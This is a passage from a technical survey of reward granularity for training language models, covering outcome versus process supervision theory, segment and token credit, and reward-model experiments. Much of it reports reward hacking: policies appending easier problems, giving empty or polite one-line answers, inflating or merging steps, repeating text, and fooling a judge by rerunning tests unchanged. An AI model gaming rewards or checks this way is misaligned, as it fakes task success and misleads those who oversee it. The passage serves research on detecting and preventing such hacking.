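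Generating several revisions and keeping the best can improve a model's edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a fine-tuned model edit each draft 20 times and discarded any edit that scored below the draft. Professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the top-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so the random surviving edit ranked only slightly better than the draft.

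An automatic filter needs to be tested first on the kind of text it will judge. COMETKiwi, a widely used quality model for translation, scored LILT's human post-edits above the machine translations only 53% of the time. Hämmerl and colleagues raised this to 67% by retraining it on edit pairs alone, but its scores then fell within a narrow range and matched translators' ratings of separate texts less well than before. Adding graded scores, calculated from how much the editor had changed, gave 60% on the pairs and a better match with the ratings.

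The most direct check is to show a second person both versions in random order, without saying which is the edit, and allow a tie. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $10 for each ranking of three paragraphs, so a team may only afford this for a sample. Checking a few hundred pairs, and counting small and large edits separately, would show which kinds of edit are reliable enough to train on.

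## When whole-response labels are enough

Whole-response labels may be enough for a model to learn which errors matter, without annotators having to locate those errors by labeling steps, marking spans or editing text. For example, answers that contain a false date should lose more often than answers that don't. With enough judgments of whole answers, a model could learn how much the false date counts against an answer.

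### Finding a fault by comparing complete answers

Suppose that naming the canal's builder is worth 2 points to users, a false date costs 3 and a digression about Cairo costs 1. The learner sees only the totals for complete answers:

| Answer | Names the builder | False date | Mentions Cairo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
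| D | No | Yes | Yes | −4 |

A and B differ only in the date, so the false date lowers the total by 3. A and C differ only in the digression, so the digression lowers it by 1. D has both faults and nothing of value, and its total of −4 means the builder's name adds 2.

Comparisons carry the same information with more noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats C 73% of the time, and 100 comparisons of such pairs estimate the one-point gap with a standard error of about 0.23. That is a lot of judgments for one fault, but a learner can get thousands of them when a program can check the final answer.

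The method fails if the faults always occur together. Suppose the policy picked up both from the same bad web page, so every answer with the false date also mentions Cairo. Comparisons then show that the two faults together lower an answer's score by 4 points, but more comparisons can't show how much each fault contributes. This does no harm as long as the policy produces both faults or neither, because the total is still right. It matters once training produces an answer with only one of them.

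### What theory says about outcome and process supervision

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this argument. In their model an output has $H$ steps and each step has a hidden reward. Process supervision records every step's reward, while outcome supervision records only the sum. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, fills them in, and then trains as if somebody had labelled the steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

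$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of labelled outputs and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage term $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ compares the policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ that produced the data:

$$C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}$$

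The numerator is how often the new policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and the denominator is how often this happens in the data. The data must therefore contain every step the new policy will take, but not every complete sequence of steps. If the data was collected by choosing one of two options at random at each of 20 steps, any single step is at most twice as common under a new policy, but a particular sequence can be about a million times as common. Under this coverage condition, outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in $H$.

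The result is surprising because errors in the learned rewards for different steps could cancel in the total. The proof relies on many different openings leading to the same state. If the errors before that state varied between openings, the later steps would have to cancel a different error for each opening. They can't, because what follows depends only on the state, so the fitted totals would be wrong too.

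Language models mostly don't meet that condition. At the level of tokens, the state is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of complete outputs, and the theorem loses its main benefit. They extend the theorem to preferences and to DPO, but expect the benefit in settings such as robotics. A reward model can still recognise "1896" as the same mistake in two differently worded answers, which may serve the same purpose in practice as shared states in the proof, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

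The theorem guarantees that total scores are accurate, but the local scores can still be wrong. For example, a learner could add a point to the opening sentence of every answer and subtract one from every closing sentence without changing any total. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it would make the scores misleading in a tool meant to show people where the mistake is.

Ren and Xie (2026) make a more exact comparison in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, outcome supervision needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ outputs in the worst case, while the known lower bound for process supervision is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If that lower bound is achievable, outcome supervision needs about $H$ times as many outputs but about the same number of labels, because each process-supervised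 output carries $H$ labels. By this measure, step labels are cheaper when labelling all the steps of one solution costs less than judging $H$ complete solutions.

### When one wrong step spoils the result

A sum of step rewards describes a proof poorly, because one invalid step can invalidate the whole proof. Ren and Xie also study outputs that succeed only if every step does. A lock with 20 switches that opens only when all of them are set correctly works the same way. Random settings open it about once in a million attempts, and a failed attempt gives almost no information about which switch was wrong. Someone who could check each switch separately would need only a few attempts. Ren and Xie prove that with outcome labels alone, any method may need a number of outputs that grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when the data covers every individual step well.

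Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, built a problem with only two steps and a reward that depends on $d$ features. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards but exponentially with outcome rewards. They also show that fitting a reward model first and optimising against it afterwards, as standard RLHF does, can be a mistake, because a wrong reward model can keep the policy in a region where new attempts never expose the error. Their algorithm fits rewards and future values together, and under suitable coverage it needs only polynomially many attempts.

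Language models don't begin by guessing at random, so *The Critical Horizon* (2026) goes too far for them when it concludes from a barrier of this kind that step-level labels for deep processes are ["not merely convenient; they are necessary"](). A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time solves 36% of problems, so both its successes and its failures are informative. The exponential bound matters for problems that the model almost never solves, where somebody has to label the steps or give the model easier problems first.

 

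Step labels also require a choice that outcome labels don't. As *The Critical Horizon* points out, a team can train for the expected number of correct steps or for the chance that all of them are correct. A policy that gets 19 of 20 steps right does well on the first objective but fails on the second.

### How many segments to judge

A team can also divide each output into segments and judge each one, as a middle option between one judgment per output and one per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of equal segments, $m$, affects regret, the total reward lost while the learner is still finding the best policy. They found that the effect depends on the kind of feedback.

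With binary feedback, the learner gets a thumbs up or down for each segment, and a higher segment reward makes a thumbs up more likely. Regret then contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. In their experiments $H$ was 100 and $r_{\max}$ was 0.5, so the factor is about 70 billion for one segment and 3.5 for 20. Measured regret also fell steeply as they added segments.

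Thumbs-up labels on long responses can saturate. Suppose a good output earns 0.5 at each of 100 steps and a mediocre one earns 0.4, for totals of 50 and 40. Both get a thumbs up practically every time, so the label doesn't distinguish them. Over a five-step segment, the totals are 2.5 and 2.0, and the chances of a thumbs up are 92% and 88%, a small difference that a learner can still measure.

With summed feedback, the learner receives each segment's total reward plus noise, and dividing a response into more segments barely helps. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total for 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10. Splitting the response into twenty five-step segments lowers the standard deviation to about 2.2 per segment, but it is 10 again when the segments are summed to estimate the reward of the whole response.

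Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to problems with very many states. They also let the algorithm choose the segment boundaries, and their bound was best with segments of equal length. But their model assumes that every segment is equally easy to judge, and a person can hardly judge half a sentence, so the result doesn't mean that annotators should judge blocks of 50 words.

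The exponential factor also depends on rewards adding up without limit as outputs get longer. Real annotators' certainty probably doesn't grow without limit. A comparison also depends only on the difference between two totals, which is small when the answers are similar. These results are therefore a good argument against labeling a long agent run with only a thumbs up, but a weaker one against comparing two short answers. They also suggest that a graded overall score could replace some of the segment labels.

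### Reading token scores from DPO

DPO trains on complete responses, but its reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\rho_\theta(y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each term can serve as a score for one token. For an ideally trained policy, the term equals $r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $r_t$ is the token's own reward and $V_t$ is roughly the reward still to come when the policy reaches token $t$. If the only reward arrives at the end, the score is the change in the expected final reward. Suppose the expected final reward for a canal answer is 1.0 until the policy writes "1896", which lowers it to 0.2. The date scores −0.8, and the true sentence about de Lesseps scores about zero because it doesn't change the expected reward.

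Jia and colleagues give a reason to reward changes in a forecast and not the forecast itself. They prove that a policy trained on the changes (the advantage function) has the same optimum as one trained on the true reward, while training on the forecasts (the Q-function) can produce a worse policy. Take two three-step solutions to a problem that the model solves half the time:

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
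|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, then wrong | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Unpromising, then right | 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Adding up the chances gives the wrong solution a higher reward. Rollout labels have the same problem when a team uses the success rates directly as rewards.

*AutoPSV* (2024) turns a verifier's forecasts into step labels for mathematics. It trains the verifier on final answers, measures its confidence after every step, and marks the first error where that confidence drops by a large enough amount. ImplicitPRM (2024) trains a language model on outcome labels with the log-ratio above as its reward, then computes step scores from the same ratio. PRIME (2025) keeps updating such a model during reinforcement learning, using the final-answer check on the policy's latest solutions, so the process reward model can follow the policy as it changes without new step labels.

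### Making a reward model consistent over prefixes

A standard reward model learns only from its output at the last token, so its outputs at earlier tokens are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. Writing $r_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $K$ for the last token, they are

$$\sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k\geq 1} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

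The left penalty pulls every earlier output towards the final score, and the right one discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. Training treats the later output in each bracket as a fixed target. An early output minimises the penalties when it equals the average final score of the responses that begin the same way. In one example, a model lists the Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

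Nikulkov also had the reward models pick the better of two responses given only the first half of each. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. Using the same network in place of PPO's separate value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without lowering quality.

The half-response test is weaker evidence of local credit than it looks, because a model could predict the winner from the tone or formatting of the opening without finding any fault in it. Nikulkov notes that the score forecasts the final result rather than measuring how good the text is so far.

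### Sharing one reward among sentences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define a sentence's reward as the change in the model's score from the start of the sentence to its end. A weighted sum of these changes gives the response's reward, which they fit to ordinary preference labels:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i) - r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\big]$$

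If the weights $w_i$ are all equal, every intermediate score cancels and only the score of the full response is left, so training does not constrain the sentence scores. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights with an attention mechanism, which is meant to favour sentences where the text so far is close in meaning to the complete response. The sentence scores therefore depend on this design assumption as well as on the preference labels. The group's 8-billion-parameter model beat a response-level model by 2.7% on RewardBench. This shows that it ranks complete responses better, but not that it gives low scores to the right sentences.

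Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, warn against dividing the reward too finely, because response-level labels are noisy and concentrating them on a few tokens amplifies the noise. They rewrite one sentence at a time and measure how much an existing reward model's score changes. A bargaining formula turns these changes into each sentence's share of the total reward, and a small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens. They report that training is more stable and preference alignment is competitive with other methods.

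The formula makes every share positive, so each sentence's reward has the same sign as the total. If the canal answer scores +2 overall, the sentence with the false date also gets a positive reward, though perhaps a smaller one. Keeping the signs the same may well make training steadier, but it prevents the formula from penalizing a fault in a good answer.

### Step credit from final answers alone

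*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the canal example. It converts each step of a solution into a vector and trains a small network to predict from all the vectors whether the final answer is right. It then moves the input gradually from blank vectors to the real ones and credits each step with its total contribution to the change in the prediction, so the credits sum to the total change. In the problem about Mia's change, the prediction might fall from 0.5 for a blank solution to 0.1 for the real one, with credits of +0.1 for step 1, −0.45 for the faulty sum in step 2 and −0.05 for step 3.

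Bao and colleagues use only the sign of a step's credit as its label. To check the label, they blank out the step and measure how the prediction changes, then drop the label if the two results differ on whether the step helped. They also look up similar steps in other solutions. If solutions with a step like "12 + 5 = 18" reach the right answer less often than average, the step gets a negative label from this comparison. They train the final process reward model on both sets of labels.

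### Edits by a stronger model are new labels

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) obtained token rewards differently. They had Claude-2 make minimal edits to improve the rejected response from each pair in an existing dataset, then trained a reward model to score tokens so that the edited version had a higher average score than the original. As with other edit pairs, the changed tokens provide most of the training signal.

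| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Win rate against a reference model |
|---|---|
| PPO with the original preferences | 46.5% |
| PPO with edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% |
| PPO with edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all the gain comes from the edited pairs. Token rewards add 0.4 points, which is well within that margin, although PPO converged in half the time with them.

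The local credit in this method comes from Claude-2, not from the whole-response labels. The original label recorded only that one response was worse than another. Claude-2 decided what was wrong with the worse response and supplied a correction. A team that uses this method therefore adds a second set of labels from a stronger model, with that model's mistakes and preferences. A Claude model also judged the win rates, which may have favoured policies trained on Claude's edits.

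### Checking inferred scores against human labels

In mathematics, researchers have compared inferred step scores with human ones, using the expert labels in ProcessBench. The first three rows below come from Nikulkov's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, and the rest come from Bao and colleagues' comparison on a single 4-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the step scores | ProcessBench, average F1 |
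|---|---|
| ABC, which divides the reward by attention weights | 24.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | 43.2 |
| Nikulkov's prefix-consistent model | 44.9 |
| Outcome label copied to every step | 29.5 |
| Rollout labels | 34.9 |
| Labels from a model judge | 57.0 |
| SPRM | 58.5 |

SPRM's result is the best evidence against finer labels. Its score is double that of copying the outcome, slightly higher than that of a model judge that read every step, and close to the 56.5 from PRM800K's human labels, though the base models differ in that last comparison. But the consensus-filtered Qwen model reached 73.5, so a team that needs to locate errors still has reason to pay for step labels of some kind.

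There is much less evidence that local scores are right for ordinary prose. Qiu and colleagues tested their reward model on complete responses and their policies on AlpacaEval, and Xu and colleagues relied on win rates and on accuracy in ranking responses. Better final performance is a fair test if the team only wants better answers, but it isn't evidence that the local scores are right, because a denser reward can speed up training even when it credits the wrong parts of a response.

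### When the whole-response labels are biased

The theorems assume that labels are right on average. Suppose instead that annotators give 1.5 extra points for each additional sentence because longer answers look more thorough. Answer C, with its digression about Cairo, now gets 2.5 points against answer A's 2, so the learner estimates that the digression is worth half a point. This estimate correctly reflects the annotators' local preferences, and more data will only make it more precise. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English data has this kind of length bias.

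Checks on the final answer are also biased, because they favour solutions that get it right by luck. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model trained only on outcomes must still learn about the steps if the outcome depends closely on whether they are correct and the model predicts the outcome well. When the outcome depends only loosely on the steps, as it did in the Omni-MATH solutions, the model can predict it without learning whether the steps are correct.

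Local labels can be biased too, but an annotator judging whether one sentence is true has less opportunity to reward length. QA-Feedback has both comparisons and spans for the same questions, so a team could use it to test directly how much this matters. They could train a sentence-level reward model on the comparisons alone, then check how often its lowest-scoring sentences are the ones workers marked.

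## How models exploit rewards at each unit

A biased reward does limited harm when it is only used to rank a few finished answers. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever raises the reward, so a small bias can dominate what the policy writes after thousands of updates. With whole-response scores, the bias has often been toward longer responses. Step scores add another weakness, because the policy also controls the number of steps.

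### Training too long on a whole-response score

Take again the annotators who give 1.5 extra points for every sentence. Suppose an answer about the canal is best at six sentences, and a reward model has learned both the true quality and the annotators' bias:

| Sentences | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 9 | 6.75 | 20.25 |
| 12 | 0 | 18 |

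A policy that starts with four-sentence responses improves in both reward and quality until it reaches six sentences. From six to nine sentences, the reward rises by another 2.25 points and quality falls by the same amount. This is over-optimization, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model only limits how much the policy lengthens its responses.

Researchers had documented both the curve and the length bias by 2023. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it (cited in Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, *Reward Under Attack*, 2026). Later projects have therefore limited how long the policy trains on such a score. For its reasoning model, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. The team kept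 only pairs with a clear gap between the answers and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. Even so, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

A policy can exploit more than length in a whole-response score. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models that write out their verdicts on mathematics solutions. One gives only a final yes or no, another judges every step first, and the third also explains each judgment. In this experiment, the policy's reward was the final verdict in all three cases. At first nothing restricted the format of the solutions, and the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The reward models judged the appended problem and gave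 full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

Policies took about 400 training steps to exploit the reward model that gave only a verdict, but only 50 to 100 to exploit the two that judged each step of a solution. Judging solutions step by step therefore didn't make the reward harder to exploit. A simple program fixed the problem by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one final answer and nothing after it. With that rule, a policy trained with the reward model that explained its judgments averaged 47.4% accuracy on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with a check on the final answer.

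The same team also tried rewarding each answer for agreeing with the majority of 16 samples. At first this worked about as well as the answer check, but after 150 steps performance collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### What each aggregation rule favours

Suppose a process reward model scores each step of three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has three steps, and the third is doubtful. Solution B adds six steps of padding to A, such as restating the question or checking that 2 + 2 = 4. Solution C is a single empty step that contains nothing false.

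| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a real attempt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B, the same with padding | 0.9 eight times, 0.3 | 7.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| C, one empty step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

None of the four rules ranks the real attempt first. The sum favours padding, while the mean, minimum and product favour the empty answer. Padding an existing solution also affects the rules differently. It raises the mean from 0.70 to 0.83 because the good steps dilute the bad one, leaves the minimum unchanged, and lowers the product.

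These weaknesses matter less when a reward model only picks among finished solutions, because a generator that wasn't trained against the reward model rarely writes an empty answer. But a policy being trained against the reward model can learn to write one every time. Good results in best-of-N selection are therefore weak evidence that an aggregation rule is safe for reinforcement learning.

### Summed rewards and the minimum

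In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing step rewards with taking their minimum during training. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to reward policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. Reinforcement learning normally credits a reasoning step with its own reward plus all later rewards. With that rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five sets of problems, down from 39.5% before training.

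One of their examples shows why. The solution has nine steps. The first three plan the work and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. In this reward model, wrong steps score below zero. The last two columns show the credit each step receives under the two rules:

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
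| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. If the policy stopped after step 3, its total would be 2.71 instead of 2.54, so it scores higher by planning and never solving anything. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. This behavior differs a little from the padding in solution B, but both happen because each additional step with a good score raises the sum.

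Their alternative, called PURE, gives every step up to the worst one the score of that worst step, and gives later steps nothing. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice they approximate this by reweighting the scores and then summing them as usual:

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t$$

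The constant $T$ controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. The table above uses $T = 1$, and step 5, the first mistake, gets the heaviest penalty. The experiments used $T = 0.1$, which is much closer to taking the minimum score. With that setting, solution A gets a reward of 0.30 and the padded solution B gets 0.31, so the six extra steps add only 0.01. Solution C still gets 0.99.

Training worked with the minimum-based rule. Each score is an average over the five problem sets at the run's best checkpoint. For the last column, training also included a check on the final answer for a tenth of the training problems.

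| Starting model | No training | Answer check only | Process rewards only | Process rewards and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Process rewards did about as well as answer checks on every problem, and reached the same accuracy on MATH in roughly 30% of the steps. Combining the two did best, but most of its largest gain came from one competition set. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat answer checks alone by five points, and 4.5 of those came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

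### The hacks that the minimum leaves open

Results from the best checkpoint also leave out what happened later in training. With process rewards alone, the policy in the main experiment started hacking the reward at step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every run of this kind. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, as in solution C. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that nothing follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error.

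Another hack came from the baseline, the average reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-average responses gain. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting an average at every step. If that average is 0.05 and two solutions have the same total reward, a three-step solution loses 0.15 and a nine-step solution loses 0.45. The policy therefore learned to put everything into one very long step. A baseline can reintroduce a preference for few steps in this way even when the aggregation rule is sensible. Subtracting the baseline per token, with the same divisor for every response, removed the incentive.

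Adding answer checks for 10% of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment, since an empty answer fails the check. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25 with or without the checks. Training also collapsed despite the checks when the team doubled the weight of the process rewards. At step 361 of that run, some responses reached the right answer but repeated themselves at great length. These passed the answer check, and the policy collapsed within five updates. When the team gave such responses no reward, the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

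### Adding steps and removing them

Rahman and colleagues saw both kinds of step hacking in one project, depending on the formula. One of their rewards combined the share of steps that the reward model marked correct with its final verdict:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. A solution with one bad step out of three gets 0.27 from the first term. Splitting the two good steps into nine raises that to 0.36 without changing the mathematics. The policy learned to do this. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several lines. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation, and the reward that caused it performed worst of the four they compared.

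Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put the whole solution in one step, so a single favourable judgment earned a full point instead of a fraction. This exploit, called step reduction, resembles PURE's one-step hack.

The most accurate of the four methods used step labels more cautiously. It rewarded steps labeled correct in successful solutions, penalized steps labeled wrong in failed ones, and gave all other steps neither reward nor penalty. Its average accuracy on three sets of problems was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for a method that used the final verdict alone. But it also needed a penalty on extra steps, because without one, solutions kept getting longer and the reward model detected fewer and fewer of the mistakes in them.

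### The labels influence which hack appears

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, repeated PURE's experiments with a reward model that had learned from no human labels or known answers. Their method asks how plausible a language model finds each possible location of the first error. It marks the steps before position $j$ with a plus and step $j$ with a minus, then adds the log-probabilities that the language model gives to those marks:

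$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

In the problem about Mia's change, suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus after step 1 and 0.7 to a minus after step 2. An error at step 2 scores $\log 0.9 + \log 0.7 = -0.46$. An error at step 1 is much less plausible, with a score of $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. The process reward model learns to predict positions with high scores. While it trains, the language model scores many solutions together, which makes the language model's judgments more reliable.

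The team compared this reward model with one trained on PRM800K's human labels from the same base model and the same solutions. Both used PURE's minimum-based rule:

| Policy | Human labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked near iteration 30 | Hacked near iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked before iteration 50 | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |

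The policies also exploited the two reward models differently. With the human-labelled reward model, policies ended up writing blank lines, which earned about 0.65. With the unsupervised one, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$ for $n$, it wrote only that there are two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and received a reward of 0.99.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues had the unsupervised model label PRM800K's steps and trained a third reward model on those labels by ordinary supervised learning. The policy stopped giving blank answers but still hacked the reward, this time by writing a full solution as one long step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to determine the type of hack more than the training method does. PRM800K's wrong solutions mostly begin with correct steps, which may teach a reward model that a solution's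 opening is nearly always correct, but nobody has tested that explanation.

In their experiments, adding answer checks for 10% of the problems did not reliably delay hacking, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking sometimes came earlier. PURE's 10% is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it won't prevent hacking with every reward model. The more robust reward model was mediocre at finding errors, with an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, while a similar model trained on PRM800K reached 56.5 in earlier work. How well a reward model finds mistakes in ordinary solutions doesn't show how it will score the strange ones a policy produces when trained against it.

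### High rewards and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues show how far reward and accuracy can diverge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward model's score as the reward, and did so separately with two reward models. The first, from the company Skywork, predicts whether a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The second was the consensus-filtered Qwen model, which had been very good at locating errors on ProcessBench, and they used its lowest step score.

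With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is another case of solution C, and using the minimum did not prevent it.

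The Skywork policy still wrote long solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested whether their content or their style earned the reward. They rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again, using problems from the following year's competition:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| The same trained solutions, rephrased | 0.472 |

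Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that reasoning improved. The policy solved almost nothing during training, so the reward model was probably also rewarding content that only looked like progress.

The experiment is deliberately harsh. A model of this size can solve very few AIME problems, so getting better at solving them would hardly have raised its reward, and exploiting the reward model was the only easy way to raise it. PURE's main experiment used a larger policy and easier problems, and training stayed stable for more than 200 steps before the policy started hacking the reward. Results this extreme shouldn't be expected in every run, but they do suggest that when a policy's only reward is a learned process score, a team should leave out problems the policy almost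 never solves.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Small steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also argued that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking and that retraining the reward model complicates the whole procedure.

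Only the first two reasons are about steps. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* rejects all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps, because of reward hacking at large scale and the resources needed to retrain them. For mathematics, code and logic, it rewards only correct answers and the required format. This supports using automatic checks wherever they exist, but offers little evidence about which unit to use elsewhere.

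Process rewards may be useful for a short training run that stops before hacking begins, but unsuitable for a long one. Cheng and colleagues ran their main experiments for 500 to 1,000 steps, and with process rewards alone, hacking had begun by step 270. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned from automatic checks alone, for 10,400 steps.

### Penalties for an agent's tool calls

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, published in October, reward a software agent at three levels. The outcome $\alpha$ is +1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails. Each stage of the work, such as finding the fault or testing the repair, gets a $\beta$ of +1 if it meets its goal and −1 if it doesn't. The two combine as

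$$r = \alpha + \big(0.2 + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\alpha = 1]\big)\,\beta$$

A successful run earns 1.5 in a good stage and 0.5 in a bad one, while a failed run earns −0.8 in a good stage and −1.2 in a bad one, so no stage label can make a failed run score higher than a successful one. The stage labels apply only when none or at least three-quarters of the attempts at a task succeed, because outcomes give little guidance in those cases.

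A language model judges some of the stage goals, and the agent can fool it. For example, if a goal requires repeated attempts at a repair, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything in between. The third level is meant to stop this with a program that checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. The program lowers the reward for any offending step to −1 or less and adds nothing for a clean tool call.

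This avoids the problem with solution B, because an agent can't collect rewards by making more calls. An agent could avoid every penalty by making no calls, but it would then fail the task and miss the outcome reward. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, 30 steps of training raised the share of software problems solved from 44.0% to 56.0% with the penalty and to 49.4% without it. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the starting model's level without the penalty and almost disappeared with it. The test was short, and a fixed list of bad patterns can only catch those its developers anticipated.

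### How judging steps can prevent a hack

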